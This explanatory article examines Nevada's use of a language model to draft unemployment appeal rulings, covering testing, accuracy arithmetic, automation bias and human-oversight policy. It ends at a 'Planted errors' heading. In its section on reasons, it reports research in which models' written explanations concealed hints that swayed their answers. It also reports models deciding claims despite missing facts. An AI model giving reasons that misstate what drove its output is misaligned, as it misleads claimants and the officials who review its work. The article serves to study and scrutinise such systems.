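1. The referee questions Elena and her manager by video call, and software transcribes the hearing.
2. The agency sends the transcript and both sides' documents to a language model on Google's Vertex AI platform.
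3. A search program finds relevant passages in a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeal rulings, and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
4. The model generates a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim, with its own analysis of the evidence and the law.
5. The referee signs the ruling and issues it, or revises it. If she revises it, the agency investigates why she and the model differed.

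With retrieval, the model doesn't have to rely on whatever Nevada law was in its training data. But the search can still return the wrong passage, and the model can misapply the right one. The model may also work from a false record, for example if the transcription software turns "I did ask" into "I didn't ask". The earlier rulings should make decisions more consistent, but if past referees were too hard on parents with childcare problems, the model may be too.

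### Two years of testing

DETR began working with Google in September 2023, and state officials approved a contract in August 2024. Gizmodo put the contract's value at $1 million, while *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk*, a student article in the law journal Fordham IPLJ, put it at about $1.38 million. By March 2026 the project's total price was $2.6 million, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of that, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

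The contract required that 90% of the tool's decisions be correct, as judged by state workers. DETR tested the tool on old appeals, and the work took longer than expected. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said that both problems had been fixed. Missing information was probably the more dangerous fault, since omissions are harder to notice than wrong citations.

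Accounts differ on when the tool went into use. In May 2025 Route Fifty described referees as already using it and quoted the state's estimate that it made approvals four times faster. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation made an equivalent claim that year in *Transforming Public Service*, its entry for an industry award, saying that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75%. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that launch was still weeks away, so the 2025 figures may come from tests or a limited trial rather than ordinary use.

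DETR also cleared most of its backlog without the tool. Pending appeals fell from more than 40,000 in 2023 to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, when the launch was still months away at the earliest.

The agency had begun using the technology on appeals by September 2026, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said nobody had reviewed cases in which the system failed or staff trusted it too much. A legislative committee has requested a bill on transparency and bias for the session that starts in February 2027.

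Claimants don't have to consent before their appeal goes through the model, and Neal objects that the state is "contracting a Nevada citizen's rights without their consent". Consent may be the wrong safeguard, since claimants don't choose their referee either, and someone with no income can't easily refuse a faster process. Telling claimants that a model drafted their ruling matters more, because Elena could then ask whether the model was given her text messages. As of early 2026, it was unclear whether the state would tell her.

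### How much time a draft saves

DETR says a draft takes five minutes and the referee's review takes 10 to 30 minutes, while a ruling written without AI takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. In 2024 the department's technology chief, Carl Stanfield, said rulings written without AI took three hours on average, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*.

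| Case | Referee writes the ruling | Model drafts, referee reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest | 10 minutes | 15–35 minutes | 5–25 minutes slower |
| Average | 3 hours | 15–35 minutes | About 2½ hours faster |

The referee can do other work while the model drafts, so only the review takes up her time. The tool still saves her no time on the quickest cases. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the tool saves time only if the review is "very cursory". That is too pessimistic for an average case, where half an hour of review would still save two and a half hours.

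Her point is stronger for long cases. A hearing can last five hours. If people speak at 150 words a minute, the transcript runs to 45,000 words, which takes three hours to read at 250 words a minute. A referee who spends 30 minutes on the review relies on her memory and notes for most of the testimony. Stanfield told Route Fifty that referees could check a draft in three to five minutes because they had been at the hearing. A review that short leaves little time to look up testimony in a dispute like Elena's.

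### What 90% means for a thousand appeals

Suppose the model drafts 1,000 rulings and 90% are correct. Then 100 are wrong. If referees catch and correct 60 of those, 40 wrong rulings go out.

The 90% figure is the contract's minimum, not a published result, and the state wanted the real figure to be somewhat higher. The 60% catch rate is an assumption that experiments with human reviewers can help test. The calculation also assumes that referees never introduce errors into a correct draft. If they did so in 1% of the 900 correct drafts, nine more people would get a wrong ruling.

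Forty wrong rulings in 1,000 would be an improvement if referees working alone made more errors than that. If they got 6% of cases wrong, for example, using the tool would mean 20 fewer wrong rulings in every 1,000. Nevada has not published an error rate for referees working alone, so nobody outside the agency can make the comparison.

The meaning of "correct" is also unclear. A draft could correctly deny a claim but cite the wrong statute, and a reviewer who checked only the outcome would pass it. If referees normally reject 70% of appeals, a program that rejected every appeal would match their decisions 70% of the time.

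If staff judged each draft by reading it, the test would also overstate the tool's accuracy, because they could only mark the errors they noticed. Suppose they notice 60% of wrong drafts, both in testing and in live use. If they mark 100 of 1,000 test drafts as wrong, about 167 (100 / 0.6) are actually wrong, and the tool's accuracy is about 83% rather than 90%. In live use, about 67 wrong rulings per 1,000 would then go out, rather than the 40 expected from the test score.

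Using old appeals could have helped Nevada avoid some of this, because a person had already ruled on each case without seeing a draft. But the original ruling may have been wrong, and reports of the tests don't mention whether staff saw that ruling before judging the draft. A better test would have two referees decide each old case separately, without the model's draft. Their rate of agreement would show how much accuracy anyone can expect, and the agency could check whether the model agrees with them as often as they agree with each other.

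### Reasons that do not explain the outcome

A language model writes findings, an account of the law and an argument connecting the two, all of which agencies previously got only from people. Lawyers rely on such written reasons to find mistakes. If a referee misread a date, her reasons will probably contain the wrong date. This works only if the reasons are connected to how she reached the outcome.

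Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and *plausible* if it convinces readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers must test faithfulness indirectly.

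One way to test a model's explanation is to change something in the input that should not affect the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes experiments that added hints at a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the hint, but their written reasoning did not mention it. The agency's original refusal, which is included in a benefits file, is a hint of this kind. If that letter swayed the model against Elena, the draft could still give her manager's testimony as the reason, and her lawyer would spend the appeal attacking testimony that had not affected the ruling.

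Another way to test a model's stated reason is to act on it and see whether the model's choice changes. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between candidate answers, each with a short profile, and state what was missing from a profile they had rejected. Rastogi then asked again after adding the missing fact or, for comparison, an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one group of three models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reason seemed to have some influence. Three other models showed no clear effect, and neither did the first three when they had six options instead of four. About 32% of the specific reasons were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing.

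These were small models answering trivia questions, and a 2026 commercial model would probably misread a short profile less often. But an agency could run the same test on its own system. If a draft denies Elena's claim because she has no evidence of asking for day shifts, staff can add a message in which she asks and generate the ruling again. If the outcome stays the same and the model offers a different reason, the original reason was probably not what decided the case. (It is also possible that the claim fails on several grounds, so one such result proves little. A pattern across many files would be better evidence.)

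*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's reasons can also vary between runs on the same input. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme that asked older models which side should win a legal dispute. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even with the randomness setting at zero. Each of the conflicting answers might have come with a persuasive argument.

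Some of the evidence is positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help others predict what it will do in new cases, so they must carry some information about its behaviour. More reasoning slightly improved explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made no difference for GPT-5.2. Partly informative explanations are useful to someone studying a model over thousands of cases, but less so to Elena, who needs to know why she lost.

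The reasons people give can also conceal what decided a case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model. A judge swayed by sympathy is unlikely to admit it in a written opinion.

A human referee who starts to write a refusal may find that she can't justify it and change her mind. She loses that chance to reconsider when a model writes the draft, because the model can produce a competent paragraph for either side. Others can still check the generated reasons against the record and the law, but the reasons don't show where the model went wrong.

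### Is a signed draft the referee's own decision?

DETR's position is that referees keep complete authority over every decision. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The law gives the power to decide the appeal to the referee, not to the software.
2. The referee attended the hearing, so she can weigh the evidence herself.
3. The draft has no effect until she signs it, and she is free to revise it.
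4. She signs only if she has checked the findings, reasons and outcome and agrees with them.
5. Someone who agrees with a text and issues it under her own authority makes it her decision, whoever wrote it.
6. Therefore, a signed ruling is the referee's own decision.

The referee's legal power, her presence at the hearing and her freedom to revise the draft show only that she could decide the case. The argument that she did decide it also depends on her really checking the draft, and on agreement being as good as a decision.

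In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll attacks the assumption that the referee checks the model's drafts. A referee has 10 to 30 minutes to second-guess a $2.6 million system that her director has publicly championed, and she slows the office down if she keeps rejecting its drafts. The procedure adds some pressure, because the agency investigates when she revises a draft but not when she signs it. The agency presumably means to investigate the model, but the referee may still have to explain her revision. The agency could remove this asymmetry by also investigating a random sample of signed drafts.

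A more careful review would not fully answer the other objection, that the referee never forms an independent first view. Without the tool, the referee in Elena's case has to decide whether to believe Elena or her manager before she can write the finding. With it, she reads, "The claimant did not request a different shift", and asks herself whether that is reasonable instead of deciding what happened. The finding is reasonable because the manager testified to it, but the opposite finding would also have been reasonable, and she might have signed that too. So in close cases the model can determine the result even when the referee is diligent and honest.

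This matters more if Elena goes to court. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a Nevada district court cannot replace the referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own, so it might be unable to overturn a ruling based on a fact the model had invented. She may be overstating the risk for a wholly invented fact, because American courts generally check whether any real evidence supports an agency's finding. The court is much less likely to disturb the finding about Elena's shifts, which the manager's testimony supports. Judges defer on such questions because the referee saw the witnesses and chose between them. The court would be deferring to a judgement that no person made if the model chose between them from a transcript, without access to tone or hesitation.

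#### The comparison with law clerks

Defenders of signed drafts can argue that a referee should be able to adopt a model's words, just as a judge can adopt those of a young law clerk. American judges have employed clerks since the 1880s, and many sign opinions that a clerk drafted, but few people conclude that the clerk decided the case.

The usual justification for letting clerks draft rulings is that the judge decides first, as in US disability hearings. In Nevada, however, the model's draft already includes an outcome. Some judges let clerks recommend an outcome before deciding themselves, and critics have long objected to this for the same reason they might object to Nevada's use of the model.

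A judge can also ask a clerk why a paragraph is there. The clerk might remember a doubt about one witness, and might have raised it without being asked. A referee can ask the model the same question, but its answer may be no more faithful than the draft. If a clerk has a wrong idea about childcare, it affects only one judge's cases for a year or two, whereas a model's wrong idea affects cases across the whole state.

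The comparison does suggest a simple improvement. Before opening the draft, the referee could record the outcome she favours and whom she believes on each disputed fact. In Elena's case this might take five minutes. The referee could then compare the model's draft with her own view, and use it mainly as a second opinion and a piece of writing. The agency would also learn how often referees and the model disagree, and how often referees abandon their first view after reading the draft. This would use up some of the time saved, and all of it on the simplest cases, but the tool has little to offer on those anyway.

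### How language models do on legal decisions

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant test. The researchers worked with Colorado's labour department and wrote 250 questions about the state's unemployment law, using the guide used to teach officials when they have enough information to decide. In 56% of the questions they left out one to four critical facts, so the right answer was that the case needed more investigation. Each system received the statutes, regulations and guidance through retrieval, much as Nevada's tool does.

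| System | Right when the facts were complete | Right when facts were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| SPEC, a checklist method | 89% | 89% |

The models came close to Nevada's 90% when they had complete facts, but they usually decided even when facts were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The prompt made this worse by asking for a "clear determination". When the researchers told the models to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, GPT 5.2 got 90% of the incomplete cases right. Its accuracy on the complete cases fell from 85% to 68%, however, because it answered "inconclusive" too often.

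SPEC divides the work into stages. The model lists what the law requires, compares each requirement with the facts, quotes the passage that meets it, and reviews its own list for gaps. It issues a decision only if no critical gap remains. The version in the table runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that scored 8% with the ordinary prompt. An agency may therefore gain more from improving its procedure than from buying a better model. But newer models might do better with the ordinary prompt. Real files are also messier than these questions, with conflicting accounts as well as missing facts.

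These results make a single accuracy figure hard to interpret. If a model is right in 90% of complete cases and 15% of incomplete ones, and a fifth of appeals are incomplete, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 15%, or 75%. In Nevada, the case goes to the model after the hearing. If the output then shows that nobody asked Elena whether she had looked for other childcare, the referee has to call the witnesses back or rule without the answer. A list of missing information would be more useful before the hearing, when the referee could still ask about it.

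Models do much better when someone else has established the facts. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 federal judges. After a car accident, the court had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which limits damages, or of Nebraska, which does not. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges chose it 52% of the time. Only older models without a reasoning stage did worse than the judges, and the difference was slight.

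GPT-5's result is impressive, but the materials included a previous judge's findings of fact, so the test didn't require deciding whom to believe. Posner and Saran also caution that a departure from the formal law isn't always a mistake. Some of the judges were applying a flexible standard and may have used the discretion it gave them. "Good cause" is similarly flexible, so a model that applies the usual reading perfectly could still be too rigid for a parent whose circumstances no earlier ruling considered.

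Drafting a whole decision is harder than choosing between two states. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad (2025)* tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Their written decisions cited provisions that didn't exist, named the wrong judicial panels and put the reasoning in the wrong place. Factual correctness averaged 72%, but accuracy in legal reasoning was below 40%. These models are more than a year old, and the newest ones would probably make fewer such errors. Still, the gap between the two scores suggests that factual accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a draft.

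In an appeal, one side may also argue better than the other. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on how easily models acting as advocates can sway 20 model configurations acting as judges. This matters in unemployment appeals, where an employer may send an experienced human resources manager and the claimant often comes alone.

### Other agencies

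When Nevada announced its plan, Gizmodo called it the first of its kind in the country. Other unemployment agencies have since adopted AI, but none appears to have announced that a language model drafts its appeal rulings. Colorado has piloted tools to help its adjudicators, and New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information at the start of a claim, as Afane and colleagues mention. This addresses missing facts while the claimant can still supply them.

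PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that machines in Kansas now handle "auto-adjudication", leaving staff to concentrate on cases that need human judgement. The term could describe ordinary coded rules that approve simple claims, and the article doesn't suggest that a language model writes the decisions. An agency might also start using a language model to draft rulings with little publicity, since a general-purpose AI office assistant can write a refusal letter without a special contract.

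### A four-part check

A referee who has recorded her own view still has to check the text she signs. Four questions cover the ways a ruling can go wrong. The mistakes in the table are invented.

| Check | Question | A possible mistake in Elena's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the record | Does each finding match the testimony or a document, and does the draft deal with evidence on the other side? | It states that she never asked for day shifts and ignores her text message to the manager |
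| Law real and current | Does each cited provision exist, and did it apply on the day she quit? | It relies on a pandemic rule that has expired |
| Law applied | Does the draft go through every part of the legal test? | It finds that she left voluntarily and never considers good cause |
| Outcome follows | Would someone who accepted the findings and the law reach this result? | It finds good cause but still denies the claim |

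The referee can check the facts using links to the source pages and a list of the documents the draft doesn't cite, the same aids that help caseworkers check a summary. The list should be required because Nevada's tool missed documents during testing.

Software can do much of the citation checking by comparing citations with the official text and its dates, but it cannot easily tell whether the draft has overlooked a more relevant provision. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that leading models all had F1 scores below 70% on a test of unemployment law across the US states. F1 combines the share of the right answers that a system finds with the share of its answers that are right. Nevada's tool has an easier task because it needs only one state's law, but it still made errors early on.

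To check how the draft applies the law, the referee needs a list of the elements of the legal test, with a fact beside each one. SPEC produces such a list. If "good cause" required a serious reason and a reasonable effort to keep the job, the draft should contain a finding on both. A blank beside either element shows the referee what to investigate, which she might miss in a fluent paragraph.

The last check is easiest with the outcome hidden. A colleague reads only the findings and the law, decides what should follow, and compares the answer with the draft. An agency could also automate a version of this check. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests models on insurance claims by having them judge each rule in one request and whether the claim is payable in another, without showing them their earlier answers. If a model finds that Elena meets every requirement but denies her claim in a separate request,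 a person should review the case.

A ruling can pass all four checks and still be wrong, because the manager may have lied convincingly. The checks find errors in the text, but only the referee's own judgement of the witnesses can catch a lie. The checks also take time. If Elena's draft contains 12 findings of fact and three citations, and each takes two minutes to verify, the referee needs 30 minutes, the top of DETR's range for a review, before she has considered the legal test or the outcome. In the three to five minutes that Stanfield described, she could verify at most two of the 15.

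## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

Nevada, Michigan and the DWP all give the same assurance about their tools, that a person makes the final decision. Whether this protects claimants from machine errors depends on five conditions:

1. The reviewer has time to check the output.
2. She can see evidence that did not come from the tool.
3. She can recognise an error when she meets one.
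4. She has the power to overrule the tool.
5. Overruling it does her no harm at work.

An error can get through if any one of the five conditions fails. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in 59%. When agencies give assurances about human review, they usually mention only the reviewer's power to overrule the system.

Most of the research concerns automation bias, which takes two forms. A reviewer may accept a wrong output, as when a caseworker stops a recipient's benefit because of an alert about income the recipient never had. A reviewer may also miss a problem because the tool raised no alert. Experiments mostly study the first form, since researchers can easily show people a wrong answer and count how many accept it.

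### Caseworkers who saw wrong suggestions

The experiment closest to benefits work is the Los Angeles trial by Gosciak and colleagues. They decided in advance which of the chatbot's suggestions would be wrong so they could measure the effect of wrong suggestions. 31 caseworkers answered 45 questions about food assistance unaided, and another 94 answered with suggestions, 53% to 100% of which were correct, depending on the caseworker. The table covers the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

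| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The fall in accuracy on easy questions is the most worrying, because most caseworkers would have answered those correctly without the chatbot. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, though, so its exact size is uncertain. Caseworkers also could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero.

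These figures make the 60% catch rate assumed earlier for Nevada's referees look optimistic. If referees did only as well as the caseworkers did on easy questions, they would correct 30 of 100 wrong drafts, and 70 wrong rulings would go out instead of 40. Referees may do better than these caseworkers, who advise on many programmes, because they know their own area of law better and have attended the hearing. But a complete draft with reasons is probably more persuasive than a one-line suggestion, which could make its errors harder to catch.

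Even so, the suggestions helped on balance. The least accurate chatbots, right 53–73% of the time, raised caseworkers' overall accuracy by eight percentage points, and the best raised it by 27. But caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. If an agency only told its staff to be more sceptical, they might accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones.

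Experiments in other fields have found similar problems. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers in India on cases where the right answer was unclear or contested. They were much more likely to follow correct advice than incorrect, but still accepted 61.7% of the incorrect answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less accurate. So were people who reported more familiarity, which suggests they misjudged their own knowledge. An agency can't rely on experienced staff to know when to check.

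### Studies that found little automation bias

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, scholars of public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no automation bias in any of them. In the first, 605 people considered a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human experts. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

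The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype *selective adherence*. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

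In the third experiment, 1,345 Dutch civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggested had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials may become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

Selective adherence could lead to biased decisions even when the tool is unbiased. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 1,000 local and 1,000 foreign claimants, and staff dismiss 80% of the flags on local claimants but only 60% of those on foreign claimants. The tool's mistakes then harm 200 local and 400 foreign claimants. The agency could truthfully report that its staff rejected 70% of the wrong flags, and a test of the tool alone would find no difference between the groups.

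These results don't contradict those from Los Angeles, because the comparisons differ. Gosciak and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine's advice with a person's. Someone who would be misled just as easily by a colleague shows no special deference to machines, though the claimant still loses her benefit. But one piece of bad advice can reach more cases when it comes from software.

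#### Recruiters and bankers who were warned

The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would correct a tool they knew could discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants had already taken an addition test and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to repay. Recruiters earned more if a person they picked had done well on the test, and bankers earned more if the person had repaid more. About a third of the participants had no software. Another third saw grades from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from one that used both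 and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the discriminatory model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The warning did not make them less likely to follow the model. Without software, participants slightly favoured women. With the discriminatory model, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The model that ignored gender removed the gender gap but left a bias over nationality.

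Yet participants hardly deferred to the software. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. This weak reliance still moved the results in the direction the model favoured, so evidence that staff often ignore a tool does not prove that they correct its faults.

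The participants were paid for picking the applicant who performed best, not for treating people fairly, which makes the results harder to compare with benefits decisions. But benefit officials also work to targets that may conflict with a claimant's interests, such as savings or cases closed.

#### Staff who caught the errors

Some reviewers do better. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites two studies of American child welfare workers who use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a fault made the software display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the score alone would have produced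 a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

These workers knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account. This gave them an important advantage over the caseworkers in Los Angeles, whom Gosciak and colleagues asked not to look anything up. A reviewer who has information besides the machine's suggestion can notice that a score does not fit the case without relying on memory alone.

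### Time and independent evidence

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, measured how long review takes in an unemployment agency. A language model drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, and eight Colorado adjudicators edited them. The adjudicators worked with the model in some weeks and without it in others, in random order, and produced 788 questionnaires on past claims. Senior colleagues then compared the questionnaires without knowing which the model had helped write.

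The model saved an average of four seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the questionnaires were no better. All eight adjudicators thought it important to edit the drafts, and on complex cases editing took as long as drafting would have. In Los Angeles, caseworkers also took about as long with suggestions as without them, a median of 37 seconds per question against 38. Careful review can use up much of the time a tool was supposed to save, so an agency that promises both a large time saving and a careful human check may be overstating the saving.

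The Colorado trial also suggests that people review more carefully in experiments than at work. Colleagues preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to those the agency had originally sent in the same cases, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest as explanations that the adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, that they had no backlog, and that they knew they were being studied. Nevada's referees would be under time pressure if the agency expected them to finish each review in the few minutes its technology chief described.

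Giving reviewers independent evidence is harder than giving them time, because agencies often remove that evidence when they automate. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) reports that officials who hear benefit appeals often defer to a system or cannot reach a different answer, because the system has replaced the criteria they used to apply. De Liban is the lawyer who challenged Arkansas's home care algorithm. If the rules define a disabled woman's needs as the hours the algorithm allocates, a hearing officer who thinks she needs more has no other standard to apply. South Africa's appeal tribunal has a similar problem when it consults the same databases that led to the refusal.

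### Permission to disagree

No experiment here directly measured what happens when managers punish reviewers for overruling software. The best evidence comes from interviews and workshops that Gaudeul and colleagues held with 13 of their participants. These participants saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that nobody told them how their decisions turned out and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

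Avoiding blame is another reason for an official to agree with the tool. If she wrongly overrules it, she alone is responsible for the error, whereas if she follows it when it is wrong, she can point out that everyone else did too.

Giving officials more freedom to overrule the software does not always help either. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) examines employment services where software recommends training for jobseekers and a local official decides. It shows with a mathematical argument and a simulation that officials can defeat a policy's aims even when they may change only a small share of the recommendations. Suppose the software recommends training for 100 of 1,000 jobseekers, and 50 of those 100 are parents and carers whom the government especially wants to help. Officials who may change 5% of the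 1,000 recommendations could deny training to all 50 parents and carers.

Reviewers who overrule the software might have good reasons, such as knowing that a course clashes with school hours, or they might think carers are bad candidates. Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that reviewers need to know what the policy is for as well as how the software works. In benefits, someone also has to check which claimants gain when staff overrule the software, because staff who correct errors only for claimants they like don't protect the others.

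### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks governments have relied on human review without checking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, such as judging how accurate a prediction is and correcting it when it is wrong. He also found that, as a result, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without making them safe.

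A legislature that would refuse to let an agency cut benefits with an unreliable algorithm might allow it if a caseworker must approve each cut, because the proposal then sounds much safer. But if the caseworker approves nearly everything, claimants face the same errors they would without review, and the requirement has only made the tool easier to adopt. The agency and its vendor can also blame the caseworker for errors, even though the caseworker chose neither the tool nor the time allowed to check each cut.

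Green proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages, and does not conclude that agencies should remove the caseworker. In the first stage, the agency must justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review will work. In the second, the public must be able to examine that justification, and a democratic body must approve it before the agency adopts the tool.

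*Rethinking the Loop*, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, defends a redesigned form of human oversight. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban agree with Green that an agency should first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate, and that a person who only approves or rejects its output is a weak safeguard. They want people, including benefit recipients, involved from a system's planning to its retirement. The overseers must have the power to change, suspend or end the system's use, and the agency must give them the staff, training and time to do so.

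Their case for review is weaker than their case for these conditions. They write that human oversight improves outcomes and reduces the likelihood of harm, but they cite Green's paper, which argues nearly the opposite. They also concede that existing research does not establish which techniques suit benefits work or what training reviewers need, so they recommend that agencies choose an approach and monitor whether it works.

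The two sides differ mainly over what should happen when the evidence is missing. Green would make the agency produce it before launch, while Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would let the agency learn from experience. Monitoring may be enough for a tool that suggests follow-up questions, since a bad suggestion wastes a little time. It is a poor answer for a tool that can stop someone's rent money, because claimants could wrongly lose that money before the agency finds out that reviewers miss most errors.

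Green's general claim that people cannot catch machine errors is too strong, since the child welfare studies show that they sometimes can. Democratic approval can also make a bad tool look acceptable, just as a caseworker's signature can. Australia's elected government, for example, approved Robodebt. The proposal's demand for evidence is more useful, because an agency can meet it by running a trial with its own staff, as Colorado did.

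### Four different reviewing tasks

Human reviewers do very different work depending on the tool. The last column of the table gives an invented test that an agency could use to measure how well its staff do it.

| Tool | What the reviewer must do | What she needs to see | A test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Investigate the claim afresh | The claimant's documents, preferably without the score | A correct claim sent to her as high-risk |
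| Flag | Verify one fact | The original record and the claimant's explanation | A record belonging to someone with the same name |
| Summary | Go back to the file | The whole file | A summary that leaves out an important page |
| Draft ruling | Judge the whole argument | The testimony, the documents and the law | A draft that ignores one side's evidence |

A reviewer cannot show that a risk score is wrong by checking a single claim. If the system gives Ana's claim a 30% chance of being wrong and the claim turns out to be correct, the score may still have been accurate. The danger is that the investigator treats the referral as evidence and keeps looking until she finds something. A flag for duplicate wages is easier to check, because the employer either reported the same wages twice or did not, and a phone call may settle it.

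The experiments cover some of these tasks better than others. Recruiters who saw grades for applicants did much the same task as officials who see a risk score, and the Los Angeles trial applies well to chatbots that answer policy questions. The Colorado adjudicators edited draft questions, in which a poor sentence does far less damage than in a ruling. None of these studies tested whether reviewers notice an omission from a summary of a benefits file or a wrong conclusion in a draft decision, which are probably the hardest errors to catch.

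### Why a low overrule rate proves little

Agencies can easily count how often staff overrule a tool, and a low rate sounds reassuring. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overrule, and *f* the share of right outputs that they overrule by mistake. Then

overrule rate = (1 − *a*)*c* + *af*

Very different offices can have the same rate. In this example, reviewers never overrule a correct draft, so *f* is zero, and every overruled draft gets the right outcome.

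| Per 1,000 drafts | Accurate tool, attentive reviewers | Weaker tool, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts overruled | 18 | 18 |
| Overrule rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Wrong rulings issued | 2 | 82 |

A high rejection rate is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean that the tool is bad or that staff distrust a good one. The caseworkers in Los Angeles reported following the chatbot about 70% of the time, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. Every rejection by caseworkers whose chatbot was always right was a mistake. A manager could not have told from the rejection rate alone which chatbot needed repair.

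The normal clearance rate also depends on the tool. If 14% of the claims that a risk score refers are wrong, careful investigators should clear about 86% of referrals. If they cleared only half, they would be missing many of the score's errors, and the low rate would not be evidence that the score is accurate.

Tracking override rates is still useful for finding changes and differences. If one referee overrules 10% of drafts and a colleague with similar cases overrules none, someone should look at both referees' files. If the rate falls suddenly across the office after managers raise the daily target, that suggests staff have stopped checking. The agency should also compare rates for different groups of claimants, which might reveal selective adherence. To find out whether the reviewer or the tool was right, though, the agency has to have someone decide a random sample of cases again without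 seeing either answer, including cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool.

### Planted errors

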